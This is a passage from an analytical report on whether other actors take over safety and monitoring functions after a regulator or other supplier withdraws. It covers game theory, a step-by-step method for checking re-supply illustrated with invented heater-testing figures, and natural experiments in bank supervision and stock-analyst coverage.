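A single candidate has no one else to wait for. It gets *b* − *c* if it acts and nothing if it doesn't, so it acts. Publicly naming one of ten candidates as the successor has the same effect if the other nine believe the announcement and stay out, because the named candidate then knows that the function will lapse unless it acts. Vague announcements that "industry" or "partners" will take over don't have this effect, because each of the ten can still wait for another to act.

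*Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* points out that someone is more likely to act when failure would do more damage. With five candidates, doubling *b* reduces the chance of a lapse from 18 percent to about 7 percent. A departing supplier that halves *c* by handing over its files achieves the same reduction.

Real people are not always as calculating as Diekmann's players. In an experiment by Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, all but one member of each group received $10, and any of them could give up $1 or $4 to help the one who had received nothing. Only one helper had to pay. Between 15 and 36 percent of participants volunteered at the first possible moment, and the researchers took this to mean that these participants wanted to be the one who helped. With enough such people, a larger group is safer. If they make up 15 percent of candidates, the chance of finding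 none is about 20 percent among ten candidates and 4 percent among twenty. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke also note that empirical studies have found positive effects of group size.

It is not clear how far this applies to institutions. Giving up $4 is very different from financing a year-long investigation. Even in the experiment, when only one person was able to help, about 20 percent refused at a cost of $1 and about 40 percent at $4. The institutions most like the eager volunteers are probably charities and research groups that exist to do this kind of work. If one of the candidates is such a group and has the money and access it needs, the formula will overstate the risk of a lapse.

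### When the job costs more than it is worth to anyone

The volunteer's dilemma assumes that each candidate would do the job if no one else could, but often none would. Suppose ten hospitals use the same infusion pump, and finding out why it sometimes fails would cost £3 million and save each hospital £1 million. The investigation would save £10 million in total, but any hospital that paid for it alone would lose £2 million. Each hospital does best by not paying, whatever the others do, so a lapse is certain.

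Naming a successor does not help here, because the named hospital still loses money. The hospitals have to share the cost, at £300,000 each, and each would rather let the other nine pay. Faias and colleagues describe a related result by Cornes and Sandler. If one of three people contributes to a public good and the other two each give that person a dollar, all three can end up better off, provided the contributor spends enough of the money on the good, but somebody has to organise the transfer.

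An actor that already bears the scattered losses is more likely to step in. If one insurer covers all ten hospitals, it saves up to £10 million by spending £3 million and needs nobody's agreement. A health ministry that pays for the hospitals and a trade association that can charge its members a compulsory fee are in a similar position. When counting candidates for Diekmann's formula, an analyst should include only those for which *b* exceeds *c*. A list of forty interested parties may contain only one such candidate, which is a better sign than finding ten, because a sole candidate can't leave the job to another.

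### One good supplier, or every supplier

The number of successors a function needs depends on how their separate efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) contrasts the usual assumption that contributions add up with two other rules. The total equals the largest single contribution under the best-shot rule and the smallest under the weakest-link rule.

An investigation report is close to a best-shot good. Once one team has worked out why a bridge collapsed and published the answer, five weaker reports add little. Containment is a weakest-link good. If twelve laboratories hold samples of a dangerous virus, the public is only about as safe as the least careful one makes it. Restaurant inspection is closer to a simple sum, since each inspection protects that kitchen's customers.

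Incentives also differ. A laboratory that neglects containment reduces everyone's protection, including its own, and care elsewhere cannot compensate. People are much more tempted to leave a report to somebody else. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* confirmed that free riding is least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under the best-shot rule.

Containment can fail after a withdrawal even when others take up most of the work, so it does not necessarily survive withdrawals better than investigation does. If a national inspectorate for the twelve laboratories closes and a university consortium takes over inspections at eleven of them, coverage falls by only a twelfth, but protection now depends on the one laboratory that nobody visits. The other eleven may also see less point in paying for expensive precautions. For containment, an analyst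 should look for the site that no candidate wants to take on, and for an investigation, the single candidate most able to do it well.

Many functions fall between these extremes. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) describes "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods as prevalent in cooperation between countries, and its examples include dike building and atmospheric monitoring. For these goods, efforts other than the smallest or largest still count, so an actor that takes up only part of a dropped function contributes more than it would at the extremes.

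### Willing but locked out

A candidate to take over a safety function can have a strong motive and plenty of money and still be unable to do the work. Investigators with subpoena power can compel people to testify or hand over documents. Without it, they can interview only those who agree, however large their budget, and the people with the most to hide are the most likely to refuse.

A university laboratory that wants to take over pre-release testing of an AI model needs the developer to provide the model before release. If the developer refuses, the laboratory can test only the version released to customers, after they have started using it.

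Some candidates can bargain for access to a firm. An insurer can threaten to refuse a policy, and a foreign government can threaten to keep a product out of its market. However, the firm may limit this access or end it after an unwelcome finding. Firms that expect a good result are also more willing to agree, so a successor that relies on consent may mostly examine the firms that need it least.

Whether an actor has the authority to step in needs a separate check. *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (Stephenson, 2005) describes how the US Congress has given private parties some of this authority. Almost every major federal environmental statute since 1970 allows citizens to sue violators. The False Claims Act, which deals with fraud by government contractors, goes further. A private person gives the Department of Justice a complaint with supporting evidence, and the department has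 sixty days to decide whether to join the case. If it declines, the person can proceed alone, and if the suit succeeds, the person receives a substantial share of the money, plus legal fees.

This arrangement provides a motive, funding and legal standing, but not access to the initial evidence, which employees and other insiders are more likely to have. It exists only where Congress has created it. Stephenson writes that when a statute is ambiguous about private suits, the Supreme Court apparently prefers to read it as rejecting them. The same group of campaigners may therefore be able to take over enforcement under one statute but not under another.

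Sometimes a private party can sue the agency for neglecting its duty. The suit could make the agency resume the function, but only if the law required the agency to perform it. If the law left that to the agency's discretion, the suit has little legal basis.

### The case for making room

Some people welcome a public supplier's withdrawal because they expect something better to replace it. A private laboratory can hardly sell crash tests while the government gives them away. After the government laboratory closes, manufacturers that want to reassure parents may pay private laboratories, which might work faster or use more realistic dummies. Stephenson writes that the potential advantages of private enforcement include innovation and pressure on agencies that have grown slack, while the potential disadvantages include excessive enforcement and a lack of accountability.

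The economics partly supports this argument. In the river example, national spending of £12 million reduced the towns' contributions to zero. When that spending ended, contributions recovered only to £7.5 million, although all three towns would have been better off with £15 million. Warr's model likewise implies that voluntary supply falls below the efficient level. Private suppliers therefore have to be considerably cheaper or more skilled than the government to make up for the smaller amount people will pay for.

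Private suppliers are most likely to take over a safety function when they can charge the people who benefit. A laboratory can sell manufacturers a seal of approval for their car seats, but a company that cleans up a river cannot withhold the benefit from households that do not pay. Buyers must also be able to tell careful testing from lax testing, or manufacturers will prefer whichever laboratory passes the most seats. Finally, the private supplier needs the same access the public one had, which is easy to get for car seats but may be much harder to get for accident evidence or unreleased software.

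It is hard to tell from the situation before a government closes its car seat testing laboratory whether private laboratories will take over. If private laboratories were already testing seats alongside the government, there is evidently a market and they can probably expand. If there were none, either the government was keeping them out or nobody would have paid them anyway, and an observer can't tell which. A neighbouring country that never had a government laboratory is better evidence. If private firms there test most new car seats and fail the dangerous ones, closing the public laboratory may do little harm. If nobody tests them there, the closure will probably leave seats untested here too.

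## How to check whether a function has been taken up

Once a supplier has gone, an analyst can look at what other actors are doing instead of predicting it. The check has seven steps:

1. Record what the old supplier did in a normal year.
2. Split that work into the six components: access, expertise, independence, coverage, publication and authority.
3. List everyone who now does any of it, with the date each began.
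4. Count the distinct cases they cover between them.
5. Grade each component against the old supplier's.
6. Estimate what would have happened without the withdrawal.
7. Date the gap.

One invented example illustrates the whole procedure. For years, a regulator tested 40 new models of electric heater annually before they went on sale, published every result, and could forbid the sale of a dangerous model. It then stopped testing heaters. Successor A, a commercial laboratory, now tests 18 models a year, and successor B, a consumers' association, tests 12.

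### The old supplier's normal year

An average of several years, ending before anyone announced the closure, is a fairer baseline than the final year, which is seldom normal. If the regulator had been losing engineers and managed only 15 heaters in its final year, A and B would look like an improvement. The best time to collect the records is while the old supplier still has a website and staff who answer questions. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book*, the UK government's guide to evaluation, lists late data collection among the things that make a measured comparison less feasible.

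The record should have an entry for each component. In the example, the regulator could demand samples from any maker, employed electrical engineers and got its budget from general taxation. It tested 40 models, published every report online and could ban sales.

### Finding the successors

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has a method for finding bodies that do similar work. GAO designed it to expose waste, but it also works for finding bodies that have taken up a dropped function. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015) advises reading laws, budgets, inspectors' reports and news coverage, interviewing people to fill gaps in the documents, and then asking the agencies concerned whether the list of bodies is complete.

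The length of the list depends on how the function is defined. GAO counted 209 federal programmes for science, technology, engineering and mathematics education in a 2012 review. An administration committee that defined a programme differently counted 252 the next year. An analyst should therefore write down the definition before searching. For example, the definition "tests new heaters for fire and shock hazards before sale" would exclude a magazine that only rates heaters for noise.

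The analyst should also note when the old supplier announced its withdrawal. If a laboratory began testing heaters four months after the announcement and two months before the closure, it may well have been responding to the announcement.

### Counting and grading

A and B together test 24 different heaters a year (18 + 12 − 6, because six models are on both lists), or 60 percent of the regulator's old total. Counting all 30 tests would put the figure at 75 percent. Annual totals would not show this overlap, so the analyst needs the model numbers. GAO similarly suggests reading case files when other records do not show whether two programmes serve the same people.

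Coverage falls further when the other components are counted. Neither A nor B can stop a sale. B pays for its own tests and publishes all 12 results. Makers pay for 16 of A's tests, and a chain of shops pays for the other two, which cover models that B does not test. These clients decide whether to publish A's results. The chain publishes none, and makers have published results for only three of the heaters that A alone tests.

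| What an analyst might count | Number | Share of the old 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests carried out | 30 | 75% |
| Different models tested | 24 | 60% |
| Models with a published result | 15 | 37.5% |
| Models with a test the maker did not pay for | 14 | 35% |
| Models with a published result the maker did not pay for | 12 | 30% |
| Models tested by someone with power to stop the sale | 0 | 0% |

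These figures do not measure the quality of the tests. Health researchers have the same problem with "contact coverage", the share of people in need of a service who receive it. It tends to overestimate the benefit because it ignores the quality of care, according to LSHTM's *To use effective coverage measures in practice we need greater harmonisation*. For heaters, the analyst could send A and B several models that the regulator had failed, without telling them the regulator's results, and see whether A and B fail them too.

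Which 16 models go untested also matters. If makers hold back their worst ones, that 40 percent could cause most of the fires.

An analyst can grade each component with the green, amber and red ratings that HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) prescribes for comparing policy options. Green could mean that the component is about as strong as before, amber that it is weaker but useful, and red that it is absent. The Treasury also requires officials to explain each rating in a brief paragraph, with the evidence and assumptions behind it. This is worth copying because a reader can then dispute a single grade without redoing the whole exercise.

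Two people should grade separately, because one person grading alone wouldn't know which scores are debatable. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 AI companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently, giving a source and a quotation each time, and agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or about three-quarters. The team attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

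### What would have happened anyway

B was already testing 12 heaters a year before the regulator withdrew, so its tests are not re-supply. If nobody had responded to the withdrawal, B's tests would still have covered 12 of the 40 models, leaving 28 untested. A then began testing 12 of those 28. Coverage is therefore now 60 percent, but re-supply has filled at most 43 percent of the gap.

It may have filled less, because A might have started testing heaters even if the regulator had stayed. Nobody can observe that alternative history, so analysts look for a similar group that kept its regulator. Suppose the regulator still tests kettles. Private tests of kettles rose from 4 to 10 a year over the period in which private tests of heaters rose from 12 to 30, perhaps because online shops had begun to ask for certificates. If private heater testing would also have grown by 6 without the withdrawal,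 then:

re-supply = (heaters after − heaters before) − (kettles after − kettles before)

= (30 − 12) − (10 − 4) = 12 tests a year

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) gives the general formula, in which *Y* is the outcome, E means the average, *D* = 1 marks the group that the change affected and *D* = 0 marks the comparison group:

effect = (E[*Y* after | *D* = 1] − E[*Y* before | *D* = 1]) − (E[*Y* after | *D* = 0] − E[*Y* before | *D* = 0])

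One of the most famous uses of this method is a 1994 study by the economists Card and Krueger, which *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) summarises. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992. Card and Krueger compared fast-food employment in New Jersey and neighbouring Pennsylvania in February and November of that year, and used the change in Pennsylvania to estimate how employment in New Jersey would have changed without the rise.

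The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the withdrawal both groups would have changed by the same amount. Any difference between those trends produces an error of the same size in the estimate, as *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) sets out. If heater testing would have grown by 10 without the withdrawal, re-supply is 8 tests, not 12. Researchers usually check whether the two groups changed in parallel in earlier years. This helps, but *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) notes that trends can be parallel before a change and diverge afterwards.

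The choice of scale can also change the answer. Private kettle tests grew by 6, or by a factor of 2.5. If heater tests had grown by the same factor without the withdrawal, they would have reached 30 anyway, and re-supply would be zero. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) argues that this dependence on scale makes it hard to keep the parallel-trends assumption uncontroversial. Since the heater estimate could be 12 or zero, the analyst needs other evidence, such as A's business plan or the date it ordered its equipment.

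The "before" figure must date from before anyone began responding to the withdrawal, a condition *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) calls no anticipation. The withdrawal must also not affect the comparison group. If A moved engineers from kettles to heaters, kettle tests would fall and the formula would overstate re-supply. The kettles would also be less safe, an effect HM Treasury calls displacement.

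When a government withdraws from a function across the whole country on one day, there may be no comparison group. For such cases, HM Treasury recommends setting out the rival explanations and looking for evidence specific enough to rule them out. Occasionally the cause is obvious without a comparison, as when people spend less time fetching water after engineers bring a supply to their village. The cause is nearly as clear when a successor takes over the regulator's unfinished cases under a contract. The Treasury would allow a conclusion without a comparison only where there is confidence that nothing else would have changed.

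### Dating the gap

The gap starts when the old supplier stops doing the work, which may be well before it is formally abolished. It ends when a successor completes its first case.

A recent example is the database of billion-dollar weather disasters that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) stopped updating in May 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that by August the nonprofit Climate Central was planning to revive it and had hired the climatologist who had led it for more than a decade. Climate Central launched its version on 22 October, after a gap of about five months, with the archive back to 1980 and new data up to June 2025. Nearly all the expertise had transferred, but access to data needed a separate check because some of the data NOAA had used was not available to outside organisations (Glasser, 2025, *Billion-dollar disaster data returns*).

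Climate Central could go back and fill in the missing months, but a heater laboratory can't do the same for models sold during a gap, because they are already in people's homes. For pre-release testing, the analyst should therefore count both the months without testing and the products that went on sale untested.

### Common errors

Announcements, proposals and bills do not show that anyone has taken up a function. In August 2025, Climate Central had a plan and a lead scientist but no database. The plan succeeded, but until October the correct entry was "announced, nothing supplied". The warning sign is that all the evidence concerns future work and nobody can point to a completed case. Memberships can mislead in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing safety information, but they credited only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, with sharing information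 with the government. Both received that credit for agreements that allowed government testers to examine their models, which do not show that any testing took place. The scores are based on public documents up to the end of 2024, so they may miss private sharing.

**A renamed body can be mistaken for a successor.** If the regulator's heater team had moved to a new Office for Home Safety with the same engineers and budget, listing the office as a successor would count a transfer as a replacement. Unbroken staff lists, budget lines and case numbers would show the transfer. The analyst should then ask what was lost in the move, such as the power to ban a sale.

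**A fall in reported cases may only mean that fewer are being counted.** FoodNet, a network that tracks food poisoning with health departments in ten states, was the US federal government's only active surveillance system for foodborne illness (Petrie-Flom Center, *Watch Out! Funding Cuts, Food Safety Surveillance, and Federalism*, 2025). In July 2025, the government cut the number of pathogens these departments must monitor from eight to two (AP, *CDC dramatically scales back program that tracks food poisoning infections*, 2025). Reporting is now optional for the other six, including listeria (CIDRAP, *CDC cuts back foodborne illness surveillance program*). If recorded listeria cases now fall, there may be fewer infections, or some health departments may have stopped counting. There is reason to suspect the second if the fall coincides with a change in who must report, and more reason if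 a separate measure, such as hospital admissions, has not fallen.

A check can come too early to show whether a function has been taken up. If an investigation normally takes a year, the lack of a report after three months is no evidence of a lapse. A successor that starts well may still not last, for instance if its only funding is a one-year grant. The simplest test for this problem is whether the old supplier would have completed a full cycle of work in the time since it stopped.

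An analyst may wrongly blame the withdrawal for a decline that has other causes. For example, cyclospora, a parasite that causes severe diarrhoea, is one of the pathogens that states no longer have to monitor. By July 2026, several states were reporting an outbreak, and *Trump's CDC Stopped Monitoring Explosive Diarrhea Parasite Before Outbreak* (McFall, 2026) noted that it followed the previous year's cut in monitoring. Reduced surveillance does not contaminate food, but it could delay detection and let an outbreak grow. To show that this happened, an analyst would need evidence that officials noticed this outbreak later than comparable ones, or that it spread further where monitoring had stopped. A comparison with salmonella, which states must still monitor, could help rule out a general rise in food poisoning that summer. Case counts alone would not be enough, because the cut may have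 changed how many cases are recorded. A claim based only on the order of events deserves little weight, and even less if the decline began before the withdrawal.

### Evidence for each verdict

To conclude that a function has been fully re-supplied, an analyst needs completed cases over at least one normal cycle, distinct coverage close to the old total, and a green grade on every component. The covered cases should include the riskiest ones, and evidence should show that the successor acted because of the withdrawal. The heaters example falls short of this standard only on the authority component.

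Partial re-supply requires some sign that the surviving components do good, such as a maker redesigning a heater after A found a fault. It also requires a link to the withdrawal. If A hired the regulator's engineers within weeks of the announcement, the heaters are probably a case of partial re-supply. If A had already planned to test heaters, 24 models still get tested, but nobody has re-supplied the function. It continues at reduced strength through suppliers that would have been there anyway. Coverage and re-supply therefore need separate entries.

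Proving re-supply in name only requires evidence that the protection is missing, for example because the successor passes heaters with known faults or because makers ignore every fault it finds. Low grades are not enough to prove this, and secrecy alone leaves the question open.

A lapse is hard to prove because a search may have missed someone who took up the function. In Wang and colleagues' scoring, a zero meant that their search had not found sufficient public evidence, and they accept that a company may have kept a commitment without documenting it. For the heaters, the makers are the best people to ask, since they would know whether anyone had requested a sample since the closure. Some may not want to admit that nobody has, so their insurers and the regulator's former engineers are worth asking too. Until they have answered, "no successor found", with the date of the search, is more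 accurate than "lapsed". The analyst can be more definite about a component that depends on legal power. If no one else has the legal power to stop the sale of a heater, that component has lapsed, even if A and B test many models.

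## What natural experiments show when a monitor is removed

It is hard to measure a monitor's effect by comparing firms with and without one, because governments tend to send more inspectors to firms that are behaving badly. Inspection can then appear to cause trouble. A natural experiment avoids this problem because an event unrelated to the firms' conduct removes the monitor. For example, an office moves to another city or a stockbroker closes its research department.

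The cases below all come from finance, where banks and listed companies file comparable figures every year, whether or not anyone is watching them closely. The monitors are bank supervisors, stock market analysts and a securities regulator, so the results need some adjustment to apply to aircraft or AI models.

### The thrifts that lost their supervisors

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, were American lenders that took deposits and mostly financed home purchases. In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them, under a federal board in Washington. In September 1983, the regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Texans had lobbied for the move since the 1950s, and the main official reason was that Dallas was easier to reach.

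*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) reports that 37 of the 48 employees in the supervision division, including its chief, resigned rather than move. Nearly all of the other eleven were clerical or junior staff, which left two field supervisors to monitor almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles. Later in the thrift crisis, supervisors normally handled no more than three thrifts each.

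Kandrac and Schlusche used difference-in-differences to compare the district's 167 federally chartered thrifts with thrifts elsewhere subject to the same rules, from the end of 1981 to mid-1985. They measured risk by the share of assets in commercial property loans, land and construction loans, and investments in subsidiaries called service corporations. Congress had only recently given thrifts more freedom to hold these assets, and most managers had little experience with them.

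Before the move, the district's thrifts held about 7.5 percent of their assets in such investments. Afterwards, the share rose by about 5 percentage points more than elsewhere, or about 3.5 points once Kandrac and Schlusche allowed for differences in local economies and in the thrifts themselves. They got similar results when they compared the district only with the neighbouring Atlanta district, and when they paired each thrift with a similar one outside the district. In their 2018 draft, they put the rise at about 7 points. They also reported that the unsupervised thrifts grew much faster than others and used accounting gimmicks to inflate their reported capital.

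The evidence weighs against oil as the main explanation, although an energy boom in Texas and Louisiana could have encouraged property lending with or without supervisors. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took on more risk than thrifts in neighbouring Missouri, and Texan thrifts did not behave differently from the rest of the district. The most convincing evidence comes from the district's commercial banks, which worked in the same local economies and could make the same kinds of loan but answered to a different supervisor. Their risky lending did not rise compared with that of similar banks elsewhere.

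The thrifts had little capital to absorb losses. By the middle of the decade, their net worth averaged about 3.5 percent of assets, or less than 1 percent if only tangible assets were counted. A thrift that put an extra 5 percent of its assets into risky projects and lost a fifth of that money would lose 1 percent of its assets, which was more than the average thrift's tangible net worth.

Thrifts that failed in the district were also more expensive to clean up. As a share of the thrift's assets, a failure there cost 48 percentage points more than one elsewhere when Kandrac and Schlusche adjusted only for its date, and about 30 points more after further adjustments. Their published article, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), attributes the difference to officials taking longer to close insolvent thrifts and to more bad assets ending up with the government's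 insurance fund. Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020) reports their estimate that the loss of supervision led to about 24 additional failures, which cost the fund about $5.4 billion.

The cost estimates are less certain than the lending estimates. Too few thrifts failed before 1983 to allow a before-and-after comparison, so Kandrac and Schlusche compared districts after the move. Failed commercial banks in the same district were not clearly more expensive than those elsewhere, which is some evidence that local conditions don't explain the difference in thrift costs.

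### Who else could have watched the thrifts

The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation, which insured the thrifts' deposits, was not an independent second check, because the board in Washington that oversaw the regional banks also ran the insurer. It had the most money at stake, which would normally make an insurer a strong candidate to step in.

Depositors had little reason to investigate a thrift when the government guaranteed their money. Some of the thrifts' rapid growth came from brokered deposits, which brokers place on behalf of savers, according to Bank Director. These savers helped finance the thrifts' risk-taking instead of restraining it.

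State supervisors had authority over state-chartered thrifts but very little over federally chartered ones. They may have put more effort into supervising state-chartered thrifts after 1983, but the study can't show whether they did because it includes only federally chartered ones.

The district also had federal examiners, who worked for Washington and did not resign in the same numbers. They had access to the thrifts' books but almost no authority. They checked for technical breaches of the rules and could not ask for corrections or judge what a loan was really worth. Those tasks belonged to the supervisors, who could also press a thrift's directors to act. The move hurt the examiners' work too, and the number of examinations did not recover until 1986.

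Two supervisors carried on after the move, so supervision did not technically lapse, but each was responsible for nearly 250 thrifts and they made little practical difference. Kandrac and Schlusche describe supervision as "essentially switched off" for about two years. Before the move, the regional bank's president had warned that supervisory skills were "not routinely available in any job market". New recruits needed training, and a federal order to cut staff at the end of 1983 made hiring harder.

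Large-scale help came only at the start of 1986, when the board's chairman called together the presidents of the other eleven regional banks. Ten of them agreed to lend staff, and 250 people spent six weeks examining the district's thrifts. Many had not had a full examination for two or three years. Enforcement actions rose 76 percent over the previous year.

The gap in risky lending between the district and the rest of the country stopped widening when the outside staff arrived, by which time it had reached more than 7 points. This fits the view that supervision had been restraining the thrifts, but it is weaker evidence than the original rise, because the main tests in the 2017 paper end in mid-1985 and property values in the energy states later fell, which could have discouraged new lending anyway. The outside staff also could not undo the loans that thrifts had already made, many of which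 later went bad.

### When shareholders pay for the replacement

Shareholders lose money when a bank does badly, so they are more likely than insured thrift depositors to pay for monitoring when a government does less of it. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* (Bisetti, 2019) tested this with a change in the rules for small American banks.

The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies, which own most US banks. In March 2006, it raised the threshold for treating a holding company as small from $150 million in assets to $500 million. Companies that fell below the new threshold no longer had to file quarterly accounts for the whole group. They filed once a year, for the parent company alone, and the Federal Reserve stopped including them in its comparisons of similar banks.

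Using data from 2004 to 2007, Bisetti compared 108 companies affected by the change, which had assets of $150 million to $500 million, to 100 unaffected companies with assets of $500 million to $850 million. The Federal Reserve announced the change late in 2005 but applied it using assets from early 2005, so companies could not shrink to get below the $500 million cutoff.

The affected companies' spending on professional fees, which Bisetti links to internal controls, rose by about 25 percent compared with the others. The market value of their shares still fell by about 7 percent relative to the book value of their equity, or about $4 million for the average company and $430 million in total. Investors evidently thought the companies were worth less with less supervision, even though the change should have saved them some trouble.

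The extra fees account for only about a quarter of the lost value. Bisetti also attributes losses to managers, who had more freedom to serve their own interests. When lending between banks froze in August 2007, the less-supervised companies showed more signs of adjusting their provisions for bad loans to manage reported earnings. Shareholders paid more but got less monitoring than before, so the lost supervision was only partly replaced.

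Fees rose mainly at companies that owned at least one business other than a bank. Companies that owned only banks showed no clear increase. The Federal Reserve was the only supervisor of the non-bank businesses, whereas other federal agencies also monitored the banks. Shareholders seem to have paid for a replacement mainly where the Federal Reserve's withdrawal left no other supervisor.

This evidence is limited because the Federal Reserve reduced its attention to these companies but did not abandon them. Professional fees also measure spending, not the quality of what it buys. Finally, shareholders want controls that protect their investment, and these do not always protect depositors or taxpayers. For example, a manager who takes large risks with insured deposits may be serving shareholders well.

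### A stricter successor

In 1989, Congress abolished the board that oversaw thrift supervision and replaced it with a new agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision. That agency acquired a reputation for leniency, particularly after large lenders such as Washington Mutual and IndyMac failed in the 2008 financial crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act abolished it, and in July 2011 its powers passed to two existing bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

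*The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2022) found that the supervisors who replaced an abolished bank regulator were stricter. Lenders that the old regulator had supervised became more likely to admit losses on their loans. The new supervisors' formal agreements with these lenders more often required better systems for rating risks, closer checks on collateral, or a review of senior managers' qualifications. More directors and executives left these lenders.

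To test whether strict supervision reduces lending, as bankers often warn, Granja and Leuz compared the thrifts' small business lending with that of other banks in the same county and year. The thrifts' lending rose by about 10 percent on average. The increase came from thrifts with plenty of capital, particularly those that had replaced directors or improved how they managed risk. Small business lending fell at thrifts with below-average capital.

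Some of the increase may have reflected the new supervisors' habits. They were used to banks that made many commercial loans and may have been uneasy about thrifts that held mostly mortgages. The rise was smaller in areas where the Comptroller's local office already supervised banks with large mortgage portfolios. Even a capable successor can change the function it takes over. Granja and Leuz think better management explains much of the rise, partly because the new lending did not bring more loan delinquencies.

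The study had no data on loans to individual borrowers, so it cannot entirely rule out a change in demand for loans. The timing also makes the extra lending harder to explain, because the thrifts' main business was mortgages and the mortgage market had just collapsed. The evidence that supervision became stricter is more direct than the explanation of the extra lending. Neither result shows whether the change reduced thrift failures.

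In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress named the successors and gave them the old agency's powers, the year before the transfer took effect. Both already supervised other banks. In 1983 the Dallas office also had legal authority, but it had to rebuild its staff while almost 500 thrifts went on lending. The 2011 case is therefore not evidence that successors appear without prompting, because the law that closed the old agency also appointed its successors.

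### More forecasts, less accurate ones

Sometimes the firm under scrutiny fills the gap itself. Brokerage firms employ analysts who study listed companies, question their managers and publish earnings forecasts. Between 2000 and 2008, 43 American brokerage firms closed their research operations because the business was no longer profitable, which ended thousands of analysts' reports on individual companies.

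*Shaping Liquidity* (Balakrishnan, Billings and colleagues, 2013) compared 2,095 pairs of similar companies, in which one had lost an analyst and the other had not. Shares in the companies that lost an analyst became less liquid, meaning investors could not trade them as easily without moving the price. The number of analysts covering these companies did not recover in the next quarter, and those who remained produced more biased research.

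The companies themselves did respond. Those that had previously issued forecasts of their own earnings, called guidance, were 4.9 percentage points more likely to issue one than the matched companies. Before the closures, 27.5 percent of them issued guidance in a typical quarter. The increase lasted about a year, and liquidity partly recovered. Anantharaman and Zhang (2011), in *Cover Me*, also found that managers gave more guidance when their companies lost analysts but did not give less when their companies gained them.

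The response depended on which analyst had gone and how much the loss hurt, as the estimates by Balakrishnan and colleagues show:

| Circumstances | Increase in the chance of a forecast (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Analyst served small private investors | 6.1 |
| Analyst served only large institutions | 1.2 (not statistically significant) |
| Analyst was within 50 miles of headquarters | 9.0 |
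| Analyst was further away | 3.1 |
| Analyst was highly rated | 13.3 |
| Analyst was not highly rated | 3.1 |
| Liquidity fell by more than the median | 5.9 |
| Liquidity fell by less than the median | 0.8 (not statistically significant) |

Companies that had never given guidance rarely started. Of 769 cases in which such a company lost an analyst, only 27 led to a first forecast in the following quarter, and liquidity in this group stayed low. Companies have reason not to start, because investors will expect them to continue and may sue if a forecast is wrong. Companies that showed signs of managing their earnings also responded less. Voluntary forecasts may therefore fail to replace lost analyst coverage at the companies where outside scrutiny was most useful.

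*Analyst Coverage and Managers' Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information* (Warren, 2021) compared 901 cases in which a company lost an analyst, through the closure or merger of a brokerage, with 901 matched cases. After the loss, managers issued more forecasts, but the forecasts became less accurate and more optimistic. A count of forecasts alone would therefore overstate how fully companies had replaced the missing analysts.

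Accuracy fell further where other monitors were weak, both at companies with fewer institutional investors of the kind that watch managers closely and at those with relatively low audit fees, which Warren treats as a sign of lighter auditing. Some evidence also suggested that the decline was concentrated among companies whose managers were opportunistically selling their own shares. Irani and Oesch (2013), in *Monitoring and Corporate Disclosure*, similarly found that the quality of companies' financial reports fell after brokerage mergers reduced coverage, particularly where shareholders had weak rights.

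Analysts had evidently both supplied information and made it harder for managers to mislead investors. A company can also supply information, but it can hardly act as a check on its own managers. The companies' forecasts replaced part of the information analysts had supplied, and liquidity improved less where the quality of those forecasts fell.

Balakrishnan and colleagues found that companies became more likely to release bad news but no more likely to release good news, whereas Warren found some evidence of more good news and none of more bad news. Warren's sample differs in that it includes brokerage mergers, runs to 2012 and covers only companies that issued forecasts both before and after the loss. For now, the increase in forecasts is well supported, but the evidence that they became less accurate comes mainly from Warren's dissertation. Warren acknowledges that such data cannot prove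 that managers intended to mislead anyone.

### Lawsuits that build on public investigations

Private lawsuits are another possible replacement for a public monitor. Americans who hope that courts will make up for a weaker regulator are assuming that private enforcement increases when public enforcement declines. If the two are complements rather than substitutes, both will decline together.

Judging by the dollar amounts in the Under Armour case, private enforcement looks far more powerful than public enforcement. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the sportswear company $9 million for misleading investors about its sales growth. Investors later won a settlement of $434 million, about 48 times as much.

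The investors got much more money than the SEC did, but the order of events suggests that they needed its investigation to get it. A court had dismissed their case, and news of the investigation gave them an opening to revive it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Private Actions Fill Public Gaps*. American law requires investors who allege securities fraud to set out specific facts early in the case, and it restricts their access to a company's internal documents until they have done so. The SEC's findings helped these investors meet that standard.

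The lawsuit supplied one component of a safety function, authority, and the SEC supplied another, access. If the investigator withdraws, private lawyers may be unable to find out enough to sue, even if they have strong reasons to.

Suppose 100 companies mislead their investors and a regulator investigates 20 of them. Investors win money from 12 of those 20 and, with less evidence, from 4 of the other 80. If the regulator stops investigating and its 20 cases become like the rest, investors will win 1 of them instead of 12, and the total will fall from 16 to 5. To keep the total at 16, investors' lawyers would have to win 16 percent of cases without the regulator's help, up from 5 percent. The example exaggerates the fall if regulators pick cases where the evidence is already strong, because investors might have won some of those without an investigation.

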